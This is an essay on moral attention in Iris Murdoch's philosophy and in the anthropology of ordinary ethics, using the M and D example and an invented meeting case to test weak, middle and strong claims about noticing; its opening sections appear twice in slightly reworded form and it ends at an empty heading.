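# Moral Attention and Perception in Everyday Ethics

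## What does it mean to say that ethics lies in what people notice?

Moral attention is the effort to see another person, or a situation, accurately and fairly. The idea owes most to the British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999), who thought that this effort was the basic task of moral life and that people's choices largely grow out of it. Since about 2000, several anthropologists have defended a related view called ordinary ethics, which holds that ethics is an aspect of everyday life, found in small acts and habits as well as in rules and dilemmas. Both views support the claim that ethics lies mainly in what people notice about one another. That claim can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

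An invented example helps to tell them apart. Ruth is in a meeting with six other people, explaining why a project is late, when a colleague talks over her. She starts again, someone else cuts in, and she stops. Fifteen minutes later, the chair needs someone to write up the revised plan and picks Ruth. Of the other six people, only Samir has noticed what happened to her.

All six heard the interruptions, but five of them missed that Ruth then went quiet and that the extra work went to her just after she had lost her turn to speak. *Noticing*, here, means that these facts register with Samir. *Judging* is a further step, in which he concludes that the group has treated Ruth unfairly. He might have concluded something else, for instance that she had finished or that she wanted the job. *Choosing* is deciding what to do about it, which could be to speak now, to find her afterwards or to let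 it go. *Acting* is doing it. He can get stuck at any step. He may think the treatment unfair but never decide what to do, or decide just as the chair closes the meeting.

The steps don't have to happen one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Iris Murdoch*, Murdoch observed that a person sometimes grasps a situation in a way that makes it obvious what to do, so they don't need to deliberate. Samir might just say "I don't think Ruth had finished" and only later work out why.

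Much of the moral philosophy of Murdoch's youth began at the point where a person judges or chooses. R. M. Hare, the most influential moral philosopher at Oxford in the 1950s, thought ethics was about what people should do and the principles for deciding it. He and others also assumed that everyone faces the same facts and that many situations raise no moral issue. On that assumption, the five colleagues who noticed nothing had no moral question to answer. Murdoch would say that we need to examine why they had none.

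### Attention, perception, salience, acknowledgment

Noticing can be a matter of luck. Perhaps Samir happened to sit opposite Ruth. Moral attention, in Murdoch's sense, is an activity in which he looks again and asks whether he has Ruth right or is casting her as a victim because he dislikes the chair. Murdoch took the word from the French philosopher Simone Weil and used it for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". According to *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought*, the obstacle is seeing people as one fears, expects or would like them to be. A person may attend in earnest and still get somebody wrong.

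Moral perception means noticing that something matters morally without first reasoning to that conclusion. If the handover of the work immediately strikes Samir as unfair, without any inference, he has perceived its unfairness in this sense. The philosopher John McDowell, who drew on Murdoch, described kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires of a person, and called it "a sort of perceptual capacity". Philosophers disagree about whether this is really perception and what corrects it when it goes wrong.

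Salience is how strongly one feature of a situation stands out to someone compared with the others. For the chair, the deadline stood out and Ruth's silence was part of the background. The chair was not necessarily callous, or even unobservant, since someone who tracks the clock, the agenda and the client's mood is noticing a great deal.

The last term, acknowledgment, comes from the American philosopher Stanley Cavell. It means responding to what one knows of another person, as opposed to merely knowing it. If Samir sees everything and goes back to his laptop, he knows what happened to Ruth but has not acknowledged it. The anthropologist Veena Das, who draws heavily on Cavell, gives another example in *Four Lectures on Ethics* (2015), by Lambek, Das and colleagues. "How much pain?" may be the right question for a surgeon to ask a patient, but it is the wrong one for the patient's mother,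 who can see her tearful face. The mother doesn't need more certainty, and her response is what matters.

### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

The **weak claim** is that one must notice before one can act well. As Murdoch wrote, "I can only choose within the world I can see". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a bystander never registers a person's distress, it is not part of the world in which the bystander chooses, and the bystander will not even try to attend to it. Evidence for the weak claim would be people with good intentions who fail because they missed something, and who do better once somebody points it out. If Samir tells the other five what he saw, and they are sincerely dismayed and let Ruth finish at the next meeting, then their earlier failure was one of noticing.

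People often do the right thing without noticing anything, which is evidence against the claim that ethics lies in what people notice. A department that assigns write-ups from an alphabetical list would have spared Ruth the extra work even if nobody in the room had noticed the problem. A defender can reply that somebody noticed it earlier, when drawing up the list. That is often true, but then the person who noticed is not the person who acts. The defender can also reply that a chair who follows the list does the right thing without *acting well*, since acting well means acting for the right reason. This saves the claim but makes it nearly true by definition. The part of the claim worth keeping seems to concern situations that no rule foresaw, such as the interruptions, which the list did nothing about.

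The weak claim also does not require people to be able to put what they notice into words. Das, in *What Does Ordinary Ethics Look Like*, mentions people who shelter someone in danger during a riot and cannot say why they did it, though they have plainly noticed something.

The **middle claim** is that moral differences between people lie mostly in what they notice. An example from Katsafanas (2024), in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, shows its appeal. Alfred tells a joke that trades on racial stereotypes. Beatrice finds it repulsive, while Clarice finds it charming and playful. The two women experience the same situation very differently before either has made any choice. If much of moral life is like this, comparing people's principles or decisions will miss most of what separates them.

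But Clarice may have noticed the stereotypes in the joke just as clearly as Beatrice did and not minded them, in which case the two women differ in what they value, not in what they notice. Samir, too, may have noticed because he already cared about Ruth or about fairness in meetings. So showing that good people notice more isn't enough to defend the middle claim. The claim gains support if people who notice the same features go on to judge and act alike, and loses support if they still differ because some are afraid of the chair or indifferent.

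Julius King, a character in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), counts against the middle claim. He is very perceptive about other people's vanity and uses what he sees to manipulate and hurt them. He notices as much as a good person would, or more. A defender of Murdoch can rightly reply that he lacks just and loving attention, but then "attention" includes good will, and the middle claim is no longer that noticing makes the difference. Murdoch was careful to write that acting well when the time comes depends "partly, perhaps largely" on what one habitually attends to. It is hard to deny that acting well depends partly on attention, but the middle claim is that it depends largely on attention, and examples cannot settle how large the share is.

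The **strong claim** is that how one attends is itself good or bad, even if no act changes. Murdoch tries to establish this with her best-known example, in which a mother-in-law comes to see her daughter-in-law more justly although her outward behaviour stays the same. To adapt the meeting example, suppose there are two versions of Samir, neither of whom says or does anything, then or later. Both see Ruth fall silent, but one feels for her and the other enjoys it. Is there a moral difference between them?

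Most people will probably say yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example: if we are amused when someone makes fun of a disabled person, that reflects on us morally, although being amused is hardly something we do. Judgments of this kind are the main evidence for the strong claim, since an experiment that measures behaviour cannot detect a difference that, by stipulation, does not affect behaviour. Explaining these judgments without the claim would count against it. For example, we may think worse of the second Samir only because we expect him to treat Ruth badly sooner or later. If the disapproval faded once we were fully convinced that he never would, the strong claim would be much harder to defend. I suspect that for many people the disapproval would weaken but not go away.

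## What does it mean to say that ethics lies in what people notice?

Moral attention is the effort to see another person, or a situation, accurately and fairly. The idea owes most to the British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999), who thought that this effort was the basic task of moral life and that people's choices largely grow out of it. Since about 2000, several anthropologists have defended a related view, which they call ordinary ethics. They hold that ethics is part of everyday life, present in small acts and habits as well as in rules and dilemmas. Both views support the idea that ethics lies mainly in what people notice about one another, but that idea can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

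An invented case helps to tell them apart. In a meeting of seven people, Ruth is explaining why a project is late when a colleague talks over her. She starts again, someone else cuts in, and she stops. Fifteen minutes later, the chair picks Ruth to write up the revised plan. Of the other six people, only Samir has noticed what happened to her.

All six heard the interruptions, but five of them missed that Ruth then went quiet and that the extra work went to the person who had just lost her turn to speak. *Noticing*, here, means that Samir becomes aware of these facts. *Judging* means that he draws a conclusion from them, in this case that the group has treated Ruth unfairly. He could instead have concluded that she had finished, for instance, or that she wanted the job. *Choosing* is deciding what to do about it, which could be to speak now, to find her afterwards or to let it go. *Acting*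 is doing it. He can get stuck at any stage. He may think the treatment unfair but never decide what to do, or decide just as the chair closes the meeting.

The steps need not come one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, Murdoch observed that a person's grasp of a situation sometimes makes it so obvious what to do that they act without deliberating. Samir might just say "I don't think Ruth had finished" and only later work out why he said it.

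Much of the moral philosophy written during Murdoch's early career started from the point at which a person judges or chooses. R. M. Hare, whose view of ethical language dominated Oxford in the 1950s, thought ethics was about what people should do and the principles for deciding it. He also assumed that everyone lives in the same world of facts, and that many situations raise no moral issue. On this view, the five colleagues who noticed nothing had no moral question to answer. Murdoch finds it morally interesting that no question arose for them.

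### Attention, perception, salience, acknowledgment

Noticing can be a matter of luck, since Samir may just have happened to sit opposite Ruth. Moral attention, in Murdoch's sense, is something he does when he looks again and asks whether he has Ruth right or is casting her as a victim because he dislikes the chair. Murdoch took the word from the French philosopher Simone Weil and used it for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought* identifies the obstacle as the habit of seeing people as one fears, expects or would like them to be. A person may attend in earnest and still get somebody wrong.

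Moral perception is noticing that something matters morally without first reasoning to that conclusion. If the handover of the work immediately strikes Samir as unfair, he has perceived the unfairness in this sense. The philosopher John McDowell, who drew on Murdoch, described kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires of a person, and called it "a sort of perceptual capacity". Philosophers disagree about whether moral perception really is perception, and about what could correct it.

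Salience is how strongly a feature of a situation stands out to someone compared with its other features. The deadline stood out to the chair, and Ruth's silence was part of the background. The chair need not have been callous, or even unobservant, since someone who tracks the clock, the agenda and the client's mood is noticing a great deal.

Acknowledgment is the American philosopher Stanley Cavell's term for responding to what one knows of another person, rather than merely knowing it. If Samir sees everything and goes back to his laptop, he knows what happened to Ruth but has not acknowledged it. The anthropologist Veena Das, who draws heavily on Cavell, illustrates the difference in *Four Lectures on Ethics* (2015), written with Lambek and colleagues. "How much pain?" may be the right question for a patient's surgeon to ask, but it is the wrong one for her mother, who can see her tearful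 face. The mother doesn't need to be more certain of her daughter's pain, and what matters is how she responds to it.

### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

The weak claim is that one must notice before one can act well. As Murdoch wrote, "I can only choose within the world I can see". Evidence for it would be people with good intentions who fail because they missed something, and who do better once somebody points it out. If Samir tells the other five what he saw, and they are sincerely dismayed and let Ruth finish at the next meeting, then their earlier failure was a failure to notice.

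People often act well without noticing anything, and this counts against the claim that ethics lies in what people notice. If the department had assigned write-ups from an alphabetical list, Ruth might have been spared the extra work even if nobody in the room had noticed a problem. A defender can reply that somebody noticed the problem earlier, when drawing up the list. That is often true, but it moves the noticing from the person who acts to somebody else. A defender can also reply that a chair who follows the list does the right thing without *acting well*, since acting well means acting for the right reason. This reply saves the claim but makes it nearly true by definition. The claim still seems worth keeping for situations that no rule foresaw, such as the interruptions, which the list would not have prevented.

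The weak claim also does not require people to put what they notice into words. Das, in *What Does Ordinary Ethics Look Like*, her contribution to the *Four Lectures*, mentions people who shelter someone in danger during a riot and cannot say why they did it, though they have plainly noticed something.

The middle claim is that moral differences between people lie mostly in what they notice. A case in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego* (Katsafanas, 2024) shows its appeal. Alfred tells a joke that relies on racial stereotypes. Beatrice finds him repulsively offensive, while Clarice finds him charming and playful. They experience the same situation very differently before either has made a choice. If much of moral life is like this, comparing people's principles or decisions will miss most of the moral differences between them.

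But Clarice may have noticed the joke's stereotypes as clearly as Beatrice did and not minded them. In that case, the two women differ in what they care about rather than in what they notice. Similarly, Samir may have noticed because he already cared about Ruth, or about fairness in meetings. So a defender of the middle claim can't just show that good people notice more. The claim is stronger if people who notice the same things go on to judge and act alike, and weaker if they still differ because some are afraid of the chair and some don't care.

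Julius King, a character in Murdoch's own novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), counts against it. He is very perceptive about other people's vanity and uses what he sees to manipulate and hurt them. A defender can rightly say that he lacks just and loving attention, but then "attention" includes good will, and noticing alone no longer makes the difference. Murdoch claimed only that the ability to act well depends "partly, perhaps largely" on what one habitually attends to. It is hard to deny that it depends partly on this. "Largely" is close to the middle claim, which no single example can settle because it is a claim about proportion.

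The strong claim is that how a person attends is itself good or bad, even if it doesn't change what they do. Murdoch argued for it with the story of a mother-in-law who comes to see her daughter-in-law more justly while her outward behaviour stays the same. Similarly, two versions of Samir could both see Ruth fall silent in the meeting and say and do nothing, then or later, but one feels for her and the other enjoys it. Is there a moral difference between them?

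Many people will say yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example: being amused when someone makes fun of a disabled person reflects badly on the person amused, even though amusement is hardly an action. Judgments like these are the main evidence for the strong claim, because an experiment that measures behaviour cannot detect a difference that, by stipulation, never affects behaviour. But people may think worse of the second Samir only because they expect him to treat Ruth badly eventually. If their disapproval disappeared once they were convinced that he never would, that would count against the strong claim.

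The names suggest that each claim builds on the one before, but the strong claim does not follow from the other two. Someone could hold that the second Samir's enjoyment is bad in itself and also that most moral differences are differences in courage.

### Ordinary ethics

As Laidlaw (2017) points out in *Ethics / morality*, anthropologists have written about morality throughout the history of their discipline. But under the influence of the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, most of them took it to consist of rules by which a society tames its members' desires, and so they had to explain why people obey. Laidlaw objects that this approach left out much of ethical life, including what happens when people doubt the values around them or face conflicting values. Around 2000, a number of anthropologists began to study ethics in its own right.

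Das and the Canadian anthropologist Michael Lambek developed the version called ordinary ethics. Das's *Life and Words* (2007) is about people in India rebuilding daily life after terrible violence, and she found ethics in that daily work. Lambek's edited collection *Ordinary Ethics* (2010) has many contributors, some of whom studied language closely. One of them, Sidnell, analysed a short conversation among friends to show its moral dimension.

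In Laidlaw's account, the argument behind the name is roughly that what people do depends on the concepts under which they do it, and concepts bring criteria with them. In the meeting, cutting in on Ruth is an *interruption*, which can be rude, accidental or justified. So even unthinking, habitual conduct is open to ethical judgment, and ethics is "immanent" in human action, meaning that it is there before anyone draws up a code. *Immanence of Ethics* (Lambek, 2013) describes ethics as "ordinary before it is extraordinary".

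Das gives the example of a parent who promises a child an ice cream after work, puts it off until the next day, and then puts it off again because of a deadline. The child learns what the word "promise" means, but also how far she can trust this parent's word and how much she matters. Nobody has used any moral term except "promise" or faced what a philosopher would call a dilemma. Accordingly, Das argues in *Ethics, self-knowledge, and life taken as a whole* that studying ethics does not mean finding a specialised vocabulary for it.

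Both anthropologists oppose the idea of ethics as a separate part of life, with rules to consult, dilemmas to resolve and verdicts to hand down. Neither denies that these exist. Lambek writes that his focus on the ordinary does not rule out attention to violence and injustice, or to hard cases such as abortion and assisted suicide. He objects to people who expect ethics to give them consistent and complete guidance, and who thereby escape the responsibility of using some judgment of their own in each new situation.

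If Lambek is right, everyone in the meeting was doing something open to ethical judgment, whether or not anybody noticed, so none of this yet shows that ethics lies in *noticing*. Das puts more stress on noticing. In *Textures of the Ordinary* (2020), she develops ordinary ethics as attentiveness to the other person, and holds that everyday life eludes us precisely because it is before our eyes. The anthropologist faces this difficulty as much as the people she studies do.

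### How Murdoch, Cavell and Das are connected

Das acknowledges her debt to Cavell in the closing paragraph of *Life and Words*, for which he wrote the foreword. Throughout the book she uses his reading of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who urged philosophers to look at how people use words in their lives. Murdoch also learned from Wittgenstein, but her emphasis on attention came mainly from Weil and Plato, and from her opposition to Hare and the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre, who both put the choosing will at the centre of ethics.

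The anthropologists seem to make little use of Murdoch. The index of the *Four Lectures* has entries for attention, acknowledgment and Cavell, but none for her. Das's references for her lecture include several works by Cavell and Wittgenstein and nothing by Murdoch. Laidlaw leaves Murdoch out of a long bibliography, though he names other philosophers he thinks his colleagues have neglected, including Martha Nussbaum and Charles Taylor. Three texts are a small sample of a large literature, but one would expect to find Murdoch in them if she were a founding figure of ordinary ethics in anthropology.

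Those who do give Murdoch that role tend to come from philosophy and literary study. *Such an Ordinary Ethics*, an article on her philosophy and its attention to language, places her at the center of a contemporary ordinary ethics. Das is linked to Murdoch indirectly, since she draws heavily on the philosopher Cora Diamond and cites Raimond Gaita, both of whom used Murdoch in their own work. Jamieson (2020), in *The Case of M and D in Context*, discusses Cavell's interpretation of Murdoch's mother-in-law story. Cavell denies that the mother-in-law's sense of herself changes, and Jamieson thinks he misses part of the transformation because he takes the story out of the context of Murdoch's other work.

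Wittgenstein influenced both Murdoch and Das, so their work is not wholly independent. But Das's ethnography is not an application of Murdoch's theory, and we can't assume that evidence for one supports the other.

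## Why did Iris Murdoch put attention before choice?

Murdoch thought that the moral philosophers around her had left out most of what a person does between choices. She made her case mainly in "Vision and Choice in Morality", her reply to the philosopher R. W. Hepburn at a 1956 conference, and "The Idea of Perfection", a 1962 lecture. The Yale Review printed the lecture in 1964, and it became the first essay in her best-known book of philosophy, *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970).

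Hepburn had argued that people try to shape their lives into meaningful patterns, and that doing so is itself a moral activity. Murdoch agreed but, as Anil Gomes recounts in *Moral Vision*, she thought Hepburn still treated such reflection as "merely preliminaries to choice". She said moral differences are "differences of vision not of choice". Here she makes the middle claim more boldly than in her later wording, "partly, perhaps largely".

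### The view she attacked

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare argued that a moral statement is a kind of instruction, which the speaker prescribes for everyone in a relevantly similar situation, and that no fact can entail such an instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the word "rude". On Hare's analysis, someone who calls a remark rude is describing it and adding their own evaluation. So two people can know the same facts and still disagree morally, because each freely decides what to prescribe.

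Stuart Hampshire's *Thought and Action* (1959) supplied a picture of the mind to go with this. Murdoch admired Hampshire and dedicated *The Sovereignty of Good* to him, but he is the main target of *The Idea of Perfection*. He wanted philosophers to stop describing people as observers and to use metaphors of touch and movement instead. He wrote "I identify myself with my will", and held that an act brings about "a recognizable change in the world". He thought that unless thinking is directed towards a conclusion, it is only daydreaming. Inner life, in his view, has "a parasitic and shadowy nature", because we can identify it only through the speech and behaviour that would normally express it.

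Murdoch compares the result to a visit to a shop. The customer walks in completely free, inspects the goods objectively and picks something. For the will to be completely free, nothing on the shelves can already be good or bad, so reason has only neutral descriptions to work with. The customer's earlier thoughts have no moral importance unless they lead to a purchase. Samuel points out in *Thin as a Needle, Quick as a Flash* that Murdoch objects to the idea of a will cut off from the rest of the person, not to the idea that people are agents.

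The shop picture has a serious argument behind it. A child learns the word "decide" by watching people say "I've decided" and then act. If the word named a private event, nobody could check whether she was using it correctly. Philosophers took this argument from Wittgenstein, and it works well for a word like "red", where what matters is whether a driver stops at the traffic lights, not what colour imagery she has. Murdoch thinks the argument is sound "over a certain range", but she objects that Hampshire and others stretched it to cover the whole of moral life.

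Murdoch thinks the image of the shop has some truth in it. When people pay their bills, she says, they are just "anybody", acting for ordinary public reasons. She doesn't replace one theory of everything with another. Banicki (2023) quotes her view that ethical theory "should remain at the level of differences", without looking behind them for a single form that all moral life takes.

### M and D

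In Murdoch's best-known example, a mother, M, dislikes her daughter-in-law, D. M finds D good-hearted but unpolished, pert, brusque and "tiresomely juvenile". She dislikes D's accent and clothes, and thinks her son has married beneath him. But M is a very correct person, so she behaves beautifully to D throughout and shows none of this.

As time passes, M could settle into her grievance, but she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and resolves, "Let me look again." Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than juvenile. She treats D just as well as she did before. Murdoch wants to say that M has been morally active in the meantime, doing something "somehow worth doing in itself".

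Each detail of the example rules out an easier explanation. If M had been cold to D and slowly become warm, Hampshire could say that the improvement lay in M's warmth, and that M's thoughts mattered as preparation for it. He can't say this because M's manners were perfect throughout.

Murdoch also suggests imagining that the young couple have emigrated or that D has died. If D is gone, she can't have grown up and become easier to like, so the change must be in M. M also can't be preparing to treat D better in future.

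M also decides to look again. A grudge can fade with age, which is no accomplishment, but M has to work to see D differently, and she may be tempted to go on enjoying caricatures of D in her imagination. In Samuel's reading, her commitment to this struggle makes her reflections inner *acts*, and not just changes that her outlook undergoes. Murdoch remarks that Hampshire's picture has curiously little place for such struggle.

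Finally, Murdoch leaves God out of the example. She considered using a religious ritual, in which inner consent can seem to be the real act, but decided that something more everyday would raise fewer difficulties. The importance of M's thoughts is therefore not supposed to depend on God seeing them.

If the example works, it supports the strong claim that how a person attends is itself good or bad, even if no act changes. M's conduct is the same before and after, yet she has done something good, so conduct is not the only thing that can be good. One case is enough to show this because Murdoch's opponents were making a claim about all cases.

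Murdoch's argument then depends on whether M really has done something good, and Murdoch has no proof of that. She says this claim is what we want "to be philosophically permitted to say". She also quotes Wittgenstein's warning that being irresistibly inclined to say something doesn't make it so.

The example also has a gap. D's death ends M's dealings with D, but not with other people. Having caught herself being a snob, M will probably be nicer to the next unpolished young person she meets, and readers may approve of her partly for that reason. The gap is easily closed if M instead looks again at D on the last afternoon of her own life, alone in a hospital bed, and dies before anyone visits. Many people would probably still think she had spent the afternoon well, but the example gives anyone who sees nothing good in it no reason to accept the strong claim.

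### Could a behaviourist describe M just as well?

Murdoch anticipates the reply that "M's view of D has changed" just means that M, if asked today for her honest opinion of D, would give a different answer from the one she would have given three years earlier. On this account, M has acquired a new disposition, and we needn't mention private activity at all. Murdoch answers that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in the meantime, since people do sometimes just find that they think differently. But her example stipulates that something did go on in M's mind.

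M may have imagined conversations with D, pictured her at dinner, or said certain words to herself. The behaviourist will ask why any of this counts as serious thought rather than what Hampshire called "the charmed and habitual rehearsal of phrases". Normally the surrounding behaviour would settle the question, but here there is none.

At this point Murdoch stops trying to produce inner items that nobody could doubt, and argues instead that talk about one's own mind can describe something one is doing even if it doesn't report on private objects: "'Not a report' need not entail 'not an activity.'" She thinks this activity is familiar, since many novels describe it and anybody could easily describe a case. She doesn't claim that M has any special authority about her own mind, and M may well be wrong about what she feels.

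This is a good reply to someone who denies that M did anything. It is less effective against a behaviourist who counts a wide range of dispositions, including dispositions to wince at D's accent, to remember one dinner and not another, or to laugh at an unkind joke. That behaviourist could probably describe M's new state of mind in full. But that wouldn't refute the strong claim, since dispositions that never lead to action might still be better or worse to have.

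A description of M's dispositions would leave out how she came by them. Suppose that another mother-in-law, who shares M's original opinions, recovers from a fever and finds that she now has M's later ones. The two women have the same dispositions. If M deserves some credit that the other woman doesn't, then M's looking matters as well as the state it led to.

Hampshire may be less opposed to M than Murdoch makes him sound. She quotes him as saying that thought must aim at a conclusion "whether in action or in judgement". M reaches the judgment that she was unfair to D, so he could perhaps count her reflections as real thinking. The deeper disagreement seems to be about belief. Hampshire held that people cannot present their own beliefs as achievements, because a belief produced by the will would not be genuine. Murdoch thinks the will influences belief all the time, for better or worse.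 Although M cannot simply decide to find D delightful, she can decide to look again, and that seems to be enough for her new view to count as partly her own work.

### Choosing within the world one can see

The story of M and D doesn't show how much of moral life is like this. Murdoch addresses that in a separate argument, which starts from an experience the existentialists emphasized. When people face a hard choice and have been through all the reasons without settling it, they often feel a kind of void. Existentialists took this feeling to be the experience of freedom, but Murdoch finds it more worrying. She quotes Sartre's own remark that by the time he deliberates, the die is already cast, and asks whether someone so detached from the world is really choosing at all.

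Murdoch argued that attention shapes people's choices before they make them. Between choices, people constantly look at things, dwell on some of them and describe them to themselves in particular words. This gradually builds up "structures of value round about us", which affect which options occur to a person and how attractive each one seems. By the time the person has to choose, "most of the business of choosing is already over". This is why she says that one can choose only within the world one can see.

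Suppose Tom has been telling funny stories for ten years about how his brother sponges off people. One evening the brother phones, sounding hesitant. Tom hears a request for money coming and says he's busy. Their sister, who has followed the brother's attempts to hold down a job, gets the same call, hears that he is frightened, and asks what has happened. Neither deliberates. Someone who examined only the moment when Tom said he was busy would find little there, because he never weighed his brother's need against his own convenience.

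This doesn't mean that Tom wasn't free, but it changes where his freedom lay. He probably couldn't have made himself hear the call differently that evening, though he could have told fewer of those stories. Murdoch describes freedom as "a small piecemeal business which goes on all the time", and says that a person has only "some continual slight control" over the direction of their vision. She even says, "If I attend properly I will have no choices". Unlike Hampshire's shopper, who wants as many goods on the shelves as possible, Tom's sister doesn't need the option of hanging up.

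If Murdoch is right, moral differences between people lie mostly in how years of looking have shaped the way they see the world, which is close to the middle claim. But the argument doesn't support the strong claim, because Tom's stories matter here for what he did when the phone rang. A utilitarian who cared only about outcomes could accept all of it and recommend attention for the same reason one recommends sleep to surgeons. The example of M and D can't support the middle claim, because Murdoch deliberately removed every difference in action from it. Neither argument can replace the other, because the first depends on attention making no difference to what people do and the second depends on it making a large difference.

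How large a difference it makes is a factual question. Murdoch answers it by asking what moral choice is like "in our experience", but introspection isn't a very reliable way to measure proportions. She also concedes that overt actions are "perfectly obviously important in themselves", and that sometimes a person does well to act by rule, against the pull of what they see, and finds that the vision follows. She went further in *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals* (1992). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had come to think that moral life can't do without duty, and that a duty such as not lying is available to people whatever their moral sensibility. Tom, for example, could have had a rule of always letting his brother finish. The middle claim becomes weaker if much good conduct comes from rules like that.

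Murdoch also writes as though people build their structures of value mainly through their own efforts of attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this fits badly with her own psychology, which implies that fantasies and egoistic wishes do much of the building, and that she neglects the stereotypes people absorb from their society. The middle claim could still hold, since people would still differ in what they notice. But if Tom got his picture of his brother from their father, for example, then Tom did little of the choosing, most of which was over before the phone rang.

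### What Murdoch took from Simone Weil

Murdoch took the word "attention" from Weil (1909–1943), a philosopher and political activist who became a kind of Christian mystic. She discovered Weil's work in the early 1950s and reviewed her *Notebooks* in 1956. For Weil, the proper object of attention is ultimately God, and attending involves emptying oneself and waiting for the truth to appear. *Murdoch on Ethical Formation in a Changing World* connects this with the French verb *attendre*, to wait. One lets other people come forth without imposing one's own will or personality on them.

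Murdoch dropped the religious part of Weil's idea of attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also made attention more active, although the entry notes that the philosopher Niklas Forsberg places her closer to Weil. M's attention seems both active and receptive, because she sets out to look again but has to wait and see what she finds.

The self gets in the way of attention. Murdoch accepted Freud's picture of the mind as an egocentric system that runs on something like mechanical energy, and she wrote of "the fat relentless ego". Her main concern was fantasy, rather than selfishness in the usual sense. M gives D everything that good manners require, but she pictures D as the silly, vulgar girl who caught her son. This picture is comfortable because it lets M experience her jealousy as good taste.

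"Unselfing" is Murdoch's word for quietening the ego so that something else can come into view, and she adapted it from Weil's *décréation*. It needn't involve other people. In one of her examples, someone is looking out of a window, anxious and brooding over a slight, and then notices a kestrel hovering. For a while there is only the kestrel, and afterwards the slight seems less important. She also says that fantasy can stop us seeing a blade of grass, just as it can stop us seeing a person. Gomes concludes that Murdoch did not believe in a special kind of vision for moral things. There is just vision, which the self can block. (Whether this is perception in the ordinary sense is a further question.)

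Trying to attend does not guarantee success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three points where a person can fail. M might never have suspected that she needed to look again. She might have tried, but found her thoughts returning to her own grievances. Or she might have kept her mind on D and still seen only the caricature. Murdoch uses "attention" for both the attempt and the success, which can make her sound more optimistic than she is.

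Murdoch thought the task has no end, because our efforts to be fair or loving always fall short and because our concepts change as we use them. A person of forty doesn't have the same idea of courage that they had at twenty. M's new view of D could improve too. "Refreshingly simple" is still rather snobbish, and another look might get M to stop measuring D against her own manners at all.

This is also Murdoch's deepest disagreement with the argument about how children learn words. A child might first learn "love" from Mary's little lamb, which followed Mary to school because it loved her. But with a concept like this, Murdoch says, "that is not the end of the matter". M is trying to learn something about loving D that she couldn't have picked up by watching other people's typical behaviour.

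### Has M become more accurate, or only kinder?

All the changes in M's view are in D's favour, which ought to make us a little suspicious, because M has reasons of her own for wanting to like D. Murdoch herself mentions that M may love her son, or may be reluctant to think of him as unfortunate or mistaken. Murdoch admits that some people might say M "deludes herself", and in real life it could be very hard to tell. She then says she is picturing a case in which love or justice would be the right description. This assumes that M has come closer to the truth about D, so the example can't also be evidence that loving attention leads people to the truth.

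Murdoch's remarks about accuracy fit together if accuracy is necessary for a just view of someone but not sufficient, though they can look inconsistent. She writes that M is trying "not just to see D accurately but to see her justly or lovingly", which suggests that justice and love go beyond accuracy. But she also writes that "when M is just and loving she sees D as she really is", which suggests that a just view is an accurate one. M could find out that D likes chocolate and is afraid of snakes without becoming any fairer to her. Julius King, the manipulator in Murdoch's novel, sees people's vanity accurately enough, but on this account he lacks any sense that they are as real as he is.

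Love might still distort M's view. The philosopher Susan Wolf, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that one can attend lovingly to somebody while fully recognising their faults. If so, attention should sometimes make people's opinions harsher. A mother-in-law who adores her charming son-in-law might begin to suspect that she just enjoys being flattered, look again and realise that he is a bully. Murdoch should count this as attention too, because she defines attention as the effort to counteract "convincingly coherent but false pictures of the world", and false pictures can be flattering. An example like this alongside M and D would have made it easier to see that attention isn't the same as kindness.

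M can at least ask herself whether her view of D depends on something about herself. Her first view depended on jealousy, and a view that depended on wanting her son to have chosen well would be no better. She can learn what to distrust this way, but not whether D really was spontaneous. As Gomes observes, the words in M's new description are ordinary, so people who knew D could argue about whether she was spontaneous or just rude, and tell stories on either side. Murdoch thinks M could get help from someone who knew D and whose way of thinking M could understand. If D is dead and there is no such person, M may never find out whether she was right.

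Attention can also go to the wrong person. Samuel brings up what the philosopher Kate Manne calls "himpathy", the excessive sympathy that people extend to a man over the woman he has wronged. Someone who dwells lovingly on the man's difficulties seems to be doing much of what Murdoch recommends. Samuel suggests that either attention is not always good, or this isn't really attention, because a gaze that leaves out the victim is unjust. The second option keeps Murdoch's definition intact, but it implies, though she doesn't spell this out, that we may need to know whom someone is ignoring to tell whether they are attending well to another person.

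### The virtuous peasant

At the start of *The Idea of Perfection*, Murdoch complains that philosophers have forgotten that "an unexamined life can be virtuous". She says they need to do justice to "both Socrates and the virtuous peasant". Yet M examines herself a good deal. If being good takes the kind of struggle M goes through, then someone who has always treated people fairly without much thought isn't good. If it doesn't, it is less clear why attention should come first.

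The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Murdoch wanted to leave room for both kinds of person, including the rare people who lack "the anxious avaricious tentacles of the self." (It adds that "peasant" was a poor choice of word, since uneducated people can be reflective too.) That doesn't explain how the two fit together, but Gomes offers a way. On his reading, the effort of attention gets its value from the better view it makes possible, not the other way round. If the peasant had met D, she might never have minded the accent, and so would have had from the start the view that M had to work for.

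This seems right as far as it goes, but if the fair view is what counts, the woman who changed her mind because of a fever did as well as M, and M seemed more admirable. Perhaps seeing someone fairly and making the effort to do so are two separate goods, and M has both. The strong claim could then be true of either.

The peasant's fair view may also take effort. Murdoch thinks that even at apparently empty moments people are making "little peering efforts of imagination", mostly without being aware of it. The peasant could be paying attention to her neighbours in this way all day without ever asking herself whether she is jealous or a snob.

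## Can people see what matters morally, and what corrects them when they see wrongly?

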